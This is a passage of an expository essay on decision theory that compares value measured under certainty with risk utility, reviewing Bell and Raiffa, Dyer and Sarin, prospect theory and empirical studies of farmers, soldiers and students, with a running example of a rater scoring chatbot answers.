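According to Dyer and Sarin, Bell and Raiffa argue that a rational person's relative risk attitude should be constant, meaning that −f″/f′ is the same at every level of v. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, explain the condition behind this idea, which they trace to Allais and Bell.

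Suppose someone is indifferent between 350 francs and an even chance of 1,000 francs or nothing. If we add 50 francs to every amount, we would expect them to be indifferent between 400 francs and an even chance of 1,050 or 50. This becomes less plausible if we add a million francs, since a rich person may treat the gamble differently. Bouyssou and Vansnick find it more reasonable to expect the indifference to hold if we add equal amounts of value instead of money. A unit of value is an equally large improvement anywhere on the scale, so adding the same number of units to every outcome seems to give no reason to become bolder or more cautious.

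If adding λ to every value never changes a preference between lotteries, then f(v + λ) and f(v) represent the same preferences. They can therefore differ only in zero and unit:

f(v + λ) = a·f(v) + b,

where a and b may depend on λ but not on v. Differentiating once gives f′(v + λ) = a·f′(v), and differentiating again gives f″(v + λ) = a·f″(v). When we divide one by the other, a cancels, so −f″/f′ is the same at v + λ as at v. Call this constant k. If k is 0, f is a straight line. Otherwise it is an exponential, and with the end points set at 0 and 1 it must be

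f(v) = (1 − e^(−kv)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

Allais claimed that the condition makes u and v coincide, but this exponential also satisfies it.

For the medical rater, f(0.6) must be 0.8. With k = 1.9, the formula gives 0.680/0.850, which is 0.80. (The same k, spread over $10, gave the curve with exponent −0.19t in the earlier example about prices.)

One lottery question determines k only if we have already assumed that f is exponential. The power function f(v) = v^0.437 also turns 0.6 into 0.8. The two functions make different predictions about how high a chance of A the rater would demand before giving up other sure answers for a gamble between A and C:

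| Value of the sure answer | Chance of A demanded, exponential f | Chance of A demanded, power f |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 37% | 50% |
| 0.35 | 57% | 63% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 91% |

A constant relative risk attitude also makes people nearly risk-neutral when little is at stake. Suppose the gap in value between the worst and best answers on another prompt is only a tenth as large as in the medical example. If we rescale that gap to run from 0 to 1, the same attitude gives a k of 0.19 instead of 1.9. For an answer 60% of the way up this scale, the rater would then demand a 62% chance of the best answer instead of 80%. This prediction requires a unit of value that is the same across prompts, which margin labels may not provide.

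Bell and Raiffa's view also conflicts with another pair of simple assumptions, that −u″/u′ is constant in money (a common simplification) and that −v″/v′ is too. Dyer and Sarin show that if both are constant but differ, the relative risk attitude can't be constant. For instance, if v = −e^(−x) and u = −e^(−2x), the relative risk attitude is eˣ, which grows with x.

### Outcomes with several attributes

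*Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Sarin, 1979) gives conditions under which the value function v can be calculated from separate scores for each attribute, such as a job's location, salary and prestige. If an improvement in one attribute is equally large whatever the other attributes are, a condition called difference independence, v can be a sum of the scores.

Smith and Dyer describe a weaker version, in which the other attributes may change the sizes of the improvements but not their order. If trade-offs between some attributes also never depend on the rest, v is either a sum or a product form, like the earlier function for quality and length of life. (*On the Difference Between the Cardinalities of Measurable Value Functions* adds that Dyer and Sarin's theorem needs a further technical condition.)

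Even when v is a sum, u may not be. With a constant positive relative risk attitude k and two attributes, we can write

u = −e^(−k(v₁ + v₂)) = −e^(−kv₁) × e^(−kv₂),

which is a product.

Suppose, for example, that the young doctor cares only about location and prestige. San Francisco and a top prestige grade are each worth 0.5 to her, while Ann Arbor and the bottom grade are each worth 0. One coin flip gives her either both advantages or neither. A second flip gives her either San Francisco with the bottom grade or Ann Arbor with the top grade. Both flips give her a 50% chance of each advantage and an average value of 0.5. If her k is 1.9, however, the first flip has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.72, because the second always gives her exactly one advantage.

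A utility function that adds up a separate score for each attribute must rate the two flips equally, because its expected value depends only on the odds for each attribute. So u and v can both be sums only if f is a straight line. An analyst who has checked that the doctor's values add up under certainty still can't assume that her risk utilities do.

### When do u and v coincide?

The two scales agree under what we can call the even-gamble condition. For any outcomes a, b, c and d:

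*The improvement from b to a is at least as large as the improvement from d to c exactly when an even gamble on a and d is at least as good as an even gamble on b and c.*

Under expected utility, the second half of the condition means that ½u(a) + ½u(d) ≥ ½u(b) + ½u(c), which rearranges to u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). The condition therefore holds exactly when differences in u represent the person's difference comparisons.

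If those comparisons determine v except for its zero and unit, then u and v are the same scale. With only a few outcomes, u and v may still differ, just as two different sets of scores fitted the doctor's comparisons of five cities.

The medical rater's three answers are such a case. The rater judges the improvement from C to B to be larger than the improvement from B to A, and prefers B to a coin flip between A and C, as the condition requires. Adding a fourth answer can reveal the conflict. Suppose the rater values D, the reply that only tells the patient to see a doctor, at 0.35. The improvement from D to A (0.65) is then larger than the improvement from C to D (0.35), so the condition requires the rater to prefer the coin flip to D. But if k is 1.9, D has a risk utility of 0.57 and the coin flip has 0.5, so the rater prefers D.

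There is a simpler test when the set of outcomes is rich enough that every lottery is exactly as good as some sure outcome. Bouyssou and Vansnick prove that u and v then coincide if any sure outcome that is as good as a coin flip between two others lies halfway between them in value. The person with the oranges passes this test for three, eight and none. Someone who accepts $1,500 in place of Bell and Raiffa's coin flip but puts the halfway point in value at $2,000 fails it.

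### Does rationality require it?

There is an appealing argument for the even-gamble condition. Suppose a coin flip gives you b on heads and d on tails, and you may improve either the heads prize from b to a or the tails prize from d to c. Since heads and tails are equally likely, it seems sensible to choose the larger improvement, as the condition requires.

This is like the housewife's choice between trading her toaster and trading her waxer, and it needs a similar assumption, that the size of an improvement on heads doesn't depend on what happens on tails. Dyer and Sarin report a result by Sarin that the even-gamble condition holds if and only if a person's ranking of improvements under one state of the world doesn't depend on the outcomes they would get under the others.

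The medical rater could reasonably reject that assumption. Suppose a coin flip gives D on heads and C on tails. Replacing D with A is a larger improvement than replacing C with D, but only the second replacement removes the 50% chance of harm. The rater may therefore think the tails prize matters more because it is the worse of the two.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow utility under risk to be any increasing function f of value under certainty, v, because a rater who maximizes the average of f(v) satisfies all four axioms. In a coin-flip gamble, the independence axiom prevents the tails prize from changing which of two heads prizes the rater prefers, but it doesn't restrict how much better the preferred prize seems.

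Bouyssou and Vansnick nevertheless argue that the condition adds little to the axioms. They consider someone who accepts the axioms and can compare preference differences precisely, and ask how this person could justify a u that differs from v. The person might mention misperceived probabilities, the pleasure or discomfort of taking a risk, or the prospect of regret or disappointment. But existing models of these effects all conflict with a strict reading of the axioms, and Bouyssou and Vansnick know of no clearly explained reason that is compatible with the axioms.

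That requires a person whose value and utility scales differ to justify the difference. They could reply that they simply want to avoid large losses of value, which doesn't require regret, thrill or misjudged probabilities. An exponential f describes this attitude and satisfies every axiom.

The challenge is still somewhat persuasive, because v already includes the harm that C would do. A rater who also avoids gambles because of that harm seems to count it twice. The rater could answer that v scores each outcome separately, so it doesn't capture the spread between outcomes, which is a feature of the gamble as a whole.

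Bouyssou and Vansnick also consider difference comparisons between lotteries. They prove that u and v coincide if the person always judges that moving from one lottery to a 50–50 mixture of it and another is as large an improvement as moving from the mixture to the other lottery. For the medical rater, this reasonable-sounding condition would mean that raising the chance of A from 0% to 50% is as large an improvement as raising it from 50% to 100%. But the two steps are unequal if k = 1.9 and each lottery is assigned the value of an equally good sure answer. The coin flip then has a value of 0.29, so the first step is worth 0.29 and the second 0.71. Bouyssou and Vansnick acknowledge that asking people for such comparisons is often unrealistic.

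### Is f a real psychological quantity?

Allais raised this problem at a 1952 conference in Paris. According to Bouyssou and Vansnick, he argued that a theory of risk must account for how people value outcomes under certainty, how they may distort probabilities, the average value of a gamble, and the spread of values around that average. If the utility function u is the same as the value function v, expected utility leaves out the spread.

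Defenders of expected utility gave two replies. Savage denied that there was a usable scale of value under certainty. Others, including the decision theorists Duncan Luce, Howard Raiffa and Peter Fishburn, replied that u and v represent different judgments and need not match, so the shape of u can reflect an attitude to spread. Allais insisted that if u exists, it must be the same as v, and later published a theorem to that effect. Bouyssou and Vansnick reject the theorem because u and v coincide only under an extra condition.

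The economist John Harsanyi held that u already measures strength of preference, because preferences between lotteries should depend only on how strongly a person feels about the outcomes. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare* (1987), he points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory disregards any pleasure or displeasure in gambling itself, and says that many people have misread u by overlooking this. But a person can dislike a wide spread of outcomes without having any feelings about gambling, so leaving those feelings out of u doesn't show that u reflects only how much the outcomes matter.

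Ng (1999) also defends Harsanyi in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, arguing that u and the older, subjective kind of utility differ only in their zero points.

The philosopher John Broome gives the name Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, to the related claim that the best prospect for a person is the one with the highest expected good. This allows caution about money, since extra money may do less good to someone who already has plenty, but it requires neutrality about risks to good itself. So if v measures good, f must be a straight line. In *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, Broome (1992) accepts that expected utility theory alone doesn't make u a measure of goodness. He argues that we can justify the hypothesis by also considering how good adds up in other settings, such as across people and times.

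Dyer and Sarin list Ellsberg and Fishburn among those who reject the even-gamble condition as a definition of strength of preference, on the ground that the axioms for strength of preference don't involve risk. Luce and Raiffa list the idea that u measures strength of preference as a fallacy.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark made a similar objection to Harsanyi, who had used risk utilities to argue for adding up people's well-being. Greaves explains the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. If u ranks outcomes by how good they are for someone, any increasing function of u ranks them the same way. Only u itself lets us rank lotteries by taking averages, but nothing in the theory shows that a scale of well-being must have that property.

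Sen wrote an imaginary dialogue in which a critic asks what numbers for well-being could mean if they are not risk utilities. The reply is that they reflect introspection about levels of welfare and the differences between them. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that Weymark and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think their proposal settles the normative question.

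Greaves thinks the dispute is merely about words. In her view, "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to define one and could not have confused it with an existing scale.

That may be right about a word that philosophers used loosely, but it doesn't settle the question for v. If a rater answers both difference comparisons and lottery questions coherently, whether a single scale fits both sets of answers doesn't depend on what we call the scales.

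Other critics accept a scale of value under certainty but doubt that f is the right way to connect it to risk. In *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, Wakker (1994) argues that economics should have one utility scale for both certainty and risk, much as physics has one concept of mass that different methods can measure. On this view, most of what f seems to capture should instead be attributed to how people treat probabilities.

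Wakker gives three reasons why the approach based on u = f(v) lost favor. Errors, unstable preferences, differences between questioning methods and distorted probabilities might explain the measured gaps between u and v. The approach also still assumes expected utility, so all the known violations of that theory, such as Allais's, count against it too. Most fundamentally, Wakker doubts that anyone can observe v.

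*Welfare vs. Utility*, a 2025 paper by the economist Franz Dietrich, also describes u as a hybrid of a person's welfare and their attitude to "intrinsic risk", meaning risk to welfare itself. It proposes a measure of welfare that captures intensity but, according to the abstract, needs only ordinal evidence, such as people's choices or their own comparisons of their welfare. The measure relies on some "natural working hypotheses", which a skeptic could reject.

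If a rater's answers give both a u and a v, then f exists, but only as a way of converting one set of answers into the other. f would also have to be stable to count as a psychological trait. For example, a k of 1.9 fitted to the rater's answer about B should predict which gambles the rater would accept in place of D, and it should stay roughly the same a week later or with different question wording.

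## Do the two scales differ when people are tested?

The two scales usually differ, but the direction varies. Starting in the early 1980s, several researchers measured v and u in the same people, using expected utility to convert answers to lottery questions into values of u.

Most of the outcomes were quantities, such as prices or hours, which makes both scales easier to measure. Suppose a soldier must move a unit by a route that takes between 12 and 24 hours, and sooner is better. To measure v, an interviewer looks for the time m where cutting the trip from 24 hours to m is as large an improvement as cutting it from m to 12. That time has a value of 0.5. Splitting each half the same way gives the times with values of 0.25 and 0.75.

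The interviewer can measure u with two kinds of lottery question. In the certainty-equivalent method, the soldier names a sure time that is as good as a coin flip between 12 and 24 hours, and that time has a utility of 0.5. In the probability-equivalent method, the interviewer fixes the sure time and varies the chance of the 12-hour trip until the soldier is indifferent. The medical rater's 0.8 for answer B came from a probability-equivalent question.

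### The first comparisons

*Strength of preference and risk attitude in utility measurement* (Krzysztofowicz, 1983) analyzes data from a new experiment and earlier ones. *Robustness of Multiple Objective Decision Analysis Preference Functions* (Klimack, 2002) summarizes its conclusions. The two scales differed. Within a single decision, an exponential f, which means a constant relative risk attitude, described people's answers. That attitude changed from one decision to another, and groups deciding together were relatively risk neutral.

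A year later, Barron, von Winterfeldt and Fischer used data that Fischer had published in 1977 to show that the scales differ in people's behavior. Their paper, *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* (1984), also derives the shapes that f can take when outcomes have several attributes. If v adds up scores for the attributes and u multiplies them, f is exponential. If both multiply, f is a power function, and if v multiplies and u adds, f is a logarithm. If both add, f is a straight line.

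In *An Empirical Investigation of Relative Risk Aversion* (1985), Keller tested these four shapes in 29 cases from four decision situations. The two scales matched in only three cases. People were relatively risk averse in ten, fewer than half.

By Klimack's count, an exponential was the best fit in nine of Keller's cases, a power function in four, a logarithm in three and a straight line in one. (The other two matches were presumably close to a straight line but slightly closer to a curve.) In the remaining twelve cases, none of the four shapes met Keller's threshold for a fit, which was a root mean square error (a kind of average distance between two curves) of at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

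### Farmers

*The relationship between risk attitude and strength of preference* (Smidts, 1997), a much larger study than Keller's, measured both scales in 253 farmers in two consecutive years. The farmers faced uncertain prices for their potatoes and had to decide, for example, how much to sell under a fixed-price contract and how much at the market price. *Decision making under risk* (Smidts, 1990), the dissertation on this research, describes two methods for each scale. For v, the farmers split price ranges into halves of equal value and rated prices directly. For u, they answered standard lottery questions and judged whole options, from which Smidts inferred their attitudes to risk.

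Smidts rejected a linear f in favor of an exponential one. The farmers varied widely, but most were relatively risk seeking. In the ordinary sense, however, nearly all were risk neutral or risk averse, and the rest were only slightly risk seeking.

These findings are compatible, as Bell and Raiffa's example with money showed. Many of the farmers presumably cared much less about each further rise in price, which by itself would have made them more cautious than they were. A developer who assumed everyone's f bends like the medical rater's would therefore adjust most of these farmers' scores in the wrong direction.

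Smidts found no significant overall change in the farmers' relative risk attitudes between the two years. But the correlation between individual farmers' results was low, so one year's measurement poorly predicted the same farmer's attitude a year later.

Much of this instability may come from the measurements. For the separate measures of risk attitude and strength of preference, correlations between the two years ranged from 0.19 to 0.45. Smidts also fitted a statistical model that treats the two methods for each scale as noisy measures of one underlying trait. In that model, the correlation between years was 0.82 for risk attitude and 0.61 for strength of preference. These higher correlations give some support to a working assumption in Fleisher's dissertation on farmers' decisions, that attitudes to risk are stable and only look unstable because of how researchers measure them.

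However, f depends on the gap between two measurements, which is harder to measure than either one. Suppose we summarize the curvature of a farmer's u in one number and the curvature of v in another, and both numbers vary equally from farmer to farmer. Each correlates at 0.4 with itself a year later, and the two correlate at 0.2 with each other, both within a year and between years. The difference between them then correlates with itself a year later at only

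(0.4 + 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2) / (1 + 1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.25.

### Soldiers

Klimack interviewed 20 US soldiers, from private to lieutenant colonel, about routes for moving a unit some 600 miles. The routes differed in how many miles lay within range of enemy artillery, how many places suited an ambush, how much fuel would be left and how long the trip would take. For each of these four attributes, the soldiers answered value questions and both kinds of lottery question.

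Results varied widely between soldiers. For artillery, one soldier's three curves nearly coincided, while another's two lottery curves agreed with each other but were far from the value curve. For ambush sites, a third soldier's value curve matched the probability-equivalent curve but not the certainty-equivalent curve.

Klimack averaged the two lottery curves to get u, and found that v differed from u by significantly more than the two lottery curves differed from each other. If v and u were the same scale and all three measurements had independent errors of the same size, the gap between v and u should be about 13% smaller than the gap between the two lottery curves, because averaging cancels some of the lottery curves' error. The result is good evidence that v and u differ, unless the value questions produced much larger errors than the lottery questions.

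A later article by Klimack and colleagues, *An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes* (2015), reports that v and u were not equivalent, that relative risk attitudes were not constant, and that an S-shaped f worked best of the five shapes tested.

An S-shaped f means that someone is relatively risk prone when choosing among poor outcomes and relatively risk averse when choosing among good ones. One example is the logistic curve σ(6v − 3), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the medical example, a rater with this f would give up a sure answer valued at 0.25 for a gamble between A and C with a 15% chance of A, but would demand an 85% chance before giving up an answer valued at 0.75. A rater with the exponential f and a k of 1.9 would demand 44% and 89%. The two raters differ mainly on bad answers, where the first would take much greater risks to get a better one.

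It is too early to prefer the S-shape in general. In the dissertation, Klimack shifted the S-curve to fit at the middle of the scale, and this extra flexibility may explain part of its success. Smidts rejected a straight line in favor of an exponential for farmers, but that does not rule out other curves. With only a few measured points per person, it is hard to tell one gentle curve from another.

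### Does one f fit a person?

According to Klimack, Bell and Raiffa hypothesized that a person's relative risk attitude is constant across all attributes of an outcome. But Keller found that the same person's attitude differed across attributes. Klimack also found that soldiers' risk attitudes were inconsistent across the four attributes of a route and often changed within the range of a single attribute.

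Some of that inconsistency could be measurement error. But in Klimack's data, the gap between the two lottery methods varied significantly between soldiers and not between attributes, so no attribute seems to have been harder to ask about than the others.

Weber and Milliman's *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (1997) examines another explanation for why some people seem cautious in one situation and bold in another. These people might have the same attitude to risk in both situations but see the options as riskier in one than in the other. A change in the measured f would then reflect a change in perception.

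Either way, an analyst can't safely measure f on an easy attribute and apply it to a difficult one. For a chatbot, lottery questions about answer length would be simpler than ones about harm to a patient, but they would be a poor substitute.

The experiments also don't show how large f's effect would be for written answers. The farmers had experience with the risks they were asked about, but annotators probably have little practice choosing between a vague answer and a 70% chance of a correct one.

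### Predicting real behavior

If u contains an attitude to risk that v lacks, u should predict risky choices better than v does. The studies of farmers come closest to testing this.

Smidts compared two models of how farmers chose to sell their potatoes. One used expected utility, and the other used expected value, which ignores attitudes to risk. The expected utility model predicted the farmers' preferences better in both years, but only slightly. Smidts's explanation is that in many pairs of options, any risk-averse person would prefer the same one, so the exact degree of risk aversion made no difference.

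Pennings and Smidts (2000), in *Assessing the Construct Validity of Risk Attitude*, interviewed 346 Dutch owners who managed their own hog farms. They compared measures based on lotteries and direct ratings with a questionnaire in which farmers agreed or disagreed with statements about risk. The measures based on lotteries better predicted what the farmers did in the market. The questionnaire agreed more closely with what farmers reported about themselves, such as how innovative they were and whether they intended to reduce risk. Pennings and Smidts also concluded that u and v are different constructs.

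Their comparison supports asking about lotteries instead of general attitudes, but it does not show that u predicts behavior better than v, because a questionnaire about attitudes does not measure a value function. Lottery answers also do not always predict what farmers do. *The predictive power of farmers’ risk attitude measures elicited by experimental methods* (2020), a Spanish study, found no evidence that lottery answers correlated with the risks farmers actually ran.

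Klimack notes that some decision analysts think the difference between the scales is too small to matter in practice. Klimack's method is to measure v for every attribute, then identify the attributes for which replacing v with u could change the recommended decision. Only those attributes need lottery questions. Klimack tried this on a decision about automatic target recognition, with an Air Force engineer as the decision maker.

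### When lottery methods disagree

A person's u should be the same whichever lottery questions an interviewer uses to measure it. If two methods give different curves for u, part of the gap between u and v may come from the choice of method.

McCord and de Neufville tested this in 1983. They picked a level of utility, found the amount that reached it on each curve, and compared the amounts. In their survey of earlier work, Abdellaoui and colleagues report that curves from different lottery methods differed as much as u and v did. In a 1986 book, von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards argued that the distinction between u and v was insignificant, partly because errors in measuring preferences were larger than the difference between them. Two years earlier, von Winterfeldt had co-written the paper demonstrating differences between the scales. He and Edwards also argued in the book that no real choice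 is free of risk, and that people face most choices repeatedly, which makes them less averse to risk.

Klimack's results with soldiers are evidence on the other side, since the soldiers' two lottery curves were closer to each other than to v. The 2015 article contrasts this with earlier work on economic decisions. The lottery curves may have been close because Klimack told the soldiers that the questions would cover similar information in different ways, to check whether their answers were consistent. The probability-equivalent questions also always came last, so soldiers may have tried to match their earlier answers. But the same instructions should also have encouraged them to make their answers for v and u agree.

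Even among the soldiers, the two lottery methods differed by 0.108 on average, by the error measure Keller used. That is more than twice Keller's limit of 0.05 for a match, so many people's u would not match their own u measured another way. Keller's finding of only three matches out of 29 is therefore weaker evidence that u and v differ than it appears.

One soldier gave opposite answers about travel time in the two types of question. The soldier preferred the gamble in the certainty-equivalent questions unless the sure time was the best possible, but refused it in the probability-equivalent questions unless it was certain to give the best time. Klimack reviewed some of the answers with the soldier in a second interview weeks later, and the soldier did not change them. The final analysis of measurement error excluded this case.

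Changing only the probability can also produce contradictions. Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 34 economics students which sure sums were as good as various gambles. The chance of the larger prize was one third in one set of questions and two thirds in the other. The utility scale ran from 0 at 5,000 French francs to 1 at a top sum that differed between students and averaged about 27,000 francs. The table shows the average answers in order of size, with the utilities that follow from expected utility.

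| Average sure sum (francs) | Chance of the larger prize | Utility of the sure sum |
|---|---|---|
| 7,047 | ⅓ | 0.11 |
| 8,976 | ⅔ | 0.44 |
| 10,011 | ⅓ | 0.33 |
| 13,329 | ⅔ | 0.67 |
| 13,979 | ⅓ | 0.56 |
| 18,205 | ⅔ | 0.89 |

Utility should rise with every row, but it falls twice. If we connect the points from each set of questions with straight lines, the two curves are about 0.19 apart at 8,976 francs. That is almost as large as the gap between the medical rater's value (0.6) and risk utility (0.8) for B.

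*Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985), by Hershey and Schoemaker, uses a stricter test. Suppose someone says that $80 for certain is as good as a 50% chance of $200. If they are later asked what chance of $200 is as good as $80 for certain, they should say 50%. Expected utility implies this, and so do theories in which people distort probabilities, because the same distortion applies both times. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite this paper among the studies that found systematic discrepancies between methods.

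Researchers have tried to design better questions. McCord and de Neufville's *Lottery Equivalents* (1986) criticizes the standard methods because their curves depend on the probabilities used, and because each question builds on earlier answers, which can magnify an error. It proposes comparing lotteries with other lotteries instead of with sure outcomes. *Equal Tails* (2015) gives all the options in a comparison the same range of outcomes. With this change, two of the standard methods gave results consistent with a third method that does not depend on how people treat probabilities.

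*Uncertainty Equivalents* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2010) found that expected utility described choices well when every option was uncertain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of people. Both standard lottery methods compare a gamble with a sure outcome. If the medical rater likes certainty itself, that preference would raise B's risk utility and look like relative risk aversion, even if the rater would choose between two uncertain options purely by their average values.

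## Does probability weighting explain the gap?

The studies of farmers and soldiers turned lottery answers into utilities by assuming that an 80% chance counts for exactly 80%. Many people don't seem to treat probabilities that way. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, a decision weight w(p) replaces the stated probability p. A gamble that gives x with probability p, and a worse outcome y otherwise, is worth

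w(p)u(x) + (1 − w(p))u(y).

Expected utility is the special case where w(p) = p. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman proposed the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and the median γ in their data on gains was 0.61. At that value, a 10% chance counts as 19%, a one-third chance as about one third, a 50% chance as 42% and an 80% chance as 61%.

The medical rater was indifferent between the vague answer B and a gamble with an 80% chance of the correct answer A and a 20% chance of the harmful answer C. With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, u(B) is therefore w(0.8), or about 0.61, which is almost the same as the v(B) of 0.6. On this account, the rater has only one scale for answers, and the caution comes from giving an 80% chance a weight below 0.8.

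One lottery answer can't show whether this account is right, because an exponential f with no weighting fits it too. But the two explanations predict different answers to other questions:

| Value of the sure answer | Chance of A demanded, exponential f and no weighting | Chance of A demanded, weighting and u = v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 37% | 12% |
| 0.35 | 57% | 36% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 79% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 95% |

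An analyst who assumed expected utility would read the last column as the rater's risk utilities. These utilities are below v for the worst answer and above it for the better ones, so f would look S-shaped. Klimack found that an S-shape worked best for soldiers, and some of their apparent relative risk attitude may have been probability weighting.

### Four ways to measure the utility of money

Abdellaoui and colleagues tested whether probability weighting accounts for the gap by measuring utility in four ways. They recruited 50 economics students in France, paid each 150 francs (about $25), and dropped three who gave erratic answers. The questions involved much larger, hypothetical sums.

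The first method, called the trade-off method, measures u without knowing w. A student compares two gambles. One pays 5,000 francs with probability ⅓ and 2,000 otherwise. The other pays t₁ with probability ⅓ and 1,000 otherwise. The interviewer looks for the t₁ that makes them equally good:

w(⅓)u(t₁) + (1 − w(⅓))u(1,000) = w(⅓)u(5,000) + (1 − w(⅓))u(2,000).

Rearranging gives

w(⅓)[u(t₁) − u(5,000)] = (1 − w(⅓))[u(2,000) − u(1,000)].

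The next question replaces 5,000 with t₁, and the answer gives t₂. The right-hand side hasn't changed, so the step from t₁ to t₂ must add as much utility as the step from 5,000 to t₁, whatever w(⅓) is. Six such questions produce six equal steps of utility.

In the second method, which involved no gambles, students named the sum s₂ for which the improvement from t₁ to s₂ seemed as large as the improvement from 5,000 to t₁, and continued in the same way up to s₆. These are difference comparisons, so they measure v.

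The other two methods used the questions about sure sums, one set with a ⅓ chance of the larger prize and the other with a ⅔ chance. Under expected utility, the two sets gave contradictory utility curves. Only 34 of the students answered these questions, because the team added them after the first 13 interviews.

Prospect theory removes most of the contradiction. Earlier studies put w(⅓) at about ⅓, so the answers for that probability need no correction. They put w(⅔) at about 0.51, which lowers the utilities from the ⅔ questions. The table compares the four scales at the three sure sums from those questions. Utility is 0 at 5,000 francs and 1 at 26,810 francs, the average end of the sixth trade-off step. The first three columns of utilities are approximate because they come from linear interpolation between average answers.

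| Sure sum (francs) | Difference judgments (v) | Trade-offs | ⅓ questions | ⅔ questions, expected utility | ⅔ questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,976 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 13,329 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 18,205 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The statistical tests are consistent with the table. The first three methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.58). Adding the ⅔ questions under expected utility produced a significant difference (p = 0.001), which was no longer significant after the correction (p = 0.6).

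Even under expected utility, an experimenter would have found a large gap between u and v by asking only about ⅔ chances, but no significant gap by asking only about ⅓ chances. This supports Wakker's suspicion that much of what f seems to capture is how people treat probabilities.

### How strong is the evidence for equality?

The sixth step ended at an average of 26,810 francs in the trade-off method and 30,161 francs in the difference judgments. This gap was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two methods give the same result. With 47 students and widely varying answers, the true average gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 8,000 francs.

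Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the difference judgments came out higher because every question referred back to the same first step, from 5,000 to t₁. They argue that this hardly affects the curvature of the scale, which matters more than the sums. When they fitted a power curve to each student's answers, the median exponent was 0.77 for trade-offs and 0.64 for difference judgments, where an exponent of 1 gives a straight line. For the ⅔ questions, the median exponent was −0.33 under expected utility and 0.77 after the correction.

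The first two methods are also quite alike. In a trade-off question, the student weighs the improvement from 5,000 to t₁ against a loss of 1,000 francs on the other branch, then weighs the next improvement against the same loss. This is close to judging that the two improvements are equal. The team added the questions about sure sums partly to check that students weren't using the same mental shortcut for both methods.

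The correction also assumes that every student has the same weighting function, so it could hide gaps in individual students. Suppose two raters both value B at 0.6 and both demand an 80% chance of A. If w(0.8) is 0.75 for one and 0.47 for the other, those are their risk utilities for B, and neither matches their v of 0.6. An analyst who applies the average weight of 0.61 to both will conclude that both match. The team's analyses of individual students gave no significant results, and they say that much larger datasets are needed.

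### Weighting is not always enough

Stalmeier and Bezembinder (1999), in *The Discrepancy between Risky and Riskless Utilities*, compared difference judgments with gambles about health. Probability weighting explained only part of the gap. After correcting for weighting alone, the difference between the two scales was still highly significant, with eight participants. The scales matched only when the questions also led people to see the outcomes in the same way, as gains or as losses, and that result comes from seven participants. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite the study as finding similar results under prospect theory, which is fair because the theory covers gains and losses as well as weighting.

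*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) compared five lottery methods. Each of 65 Spanish economics students attended five sessions, one per method, at least a week apart. The students considered two states of poor health, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years. The milder state involved moderate pain and anxiety and some trouble walking and washing.

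These are the results for 38 years in the milder state. The utilities are on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). They follow from the median answers if expected utility holds and every year counts equally. Each gamble is between the stated outcome and death.

| What the student had to state | Median answer | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years that make the gamble as good as 38 sure years in poor health | 46 years | 0.87 |
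| Chance of 38 healthy years as good as 38 sure years in poor health | 72% | 0.72 |
| Sure years in poor health as good as that gamble | 42 years | 0.65 |
| Chance of 38 healthy years as good as a 35% chance of 38 years in poor health | 17% | 0.49 |
| Healthy years, at a 35% chance, as good as a 35% chance of 38 years in poor health | 18 years | 0.47 |

The three methods that involve a sure outcome give higher utilities than the two that compare gambles with gambles. Under expected utility, 44 of the 60 comparisons between pairs of methods, across both health states and all three durations, showed significant differences. Prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameter values reduced this to 33, and fitting the theory to the students' own answers reduced it to 15. The fitted version had more parameters to adjust, so part of its advantage was to be expected.

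All five methods use lotteries, so the experiment tests whether people have one consistent u, and not whether u equals v. It does show how much the correction depends on details. In prospect theory, people also show loss aversion, which means that a loss counts for more than an equal gain. Someone offered a gamble in place of a sure outcome may treat the sure outcome as already theirs. For the medical rater, A would then be a gain of 1 − u(B) and C a loss of u(B). Indifference at 80% means that

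w⁺(0.8) × (1 − u(B)) = λ × w⁻(0.2) × u(B),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses, and λ is the strength of loss aversion. The same answer from the rater now leads to several different utilities:

| Assumption | Implied u(B) |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.80 |
| Weighting only, 1992 values | 0.61 |
| Weighting and loss aversion, 1992 values (λ = 2.25) | 0.51 |
| Weighting and loss aversion, the Spanish students' median values | 0.60 to 0.73 |

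Since v(B) is 0.6, the rater could be relatively risk averse, neutral or prone, depending on which row applies. The close match between 0.61 and 0.6 therefore isn't strong evidence that weighting explains this rater's caution. The Spanish students also varied widely, so no single row will fit everyone.

### Later tests

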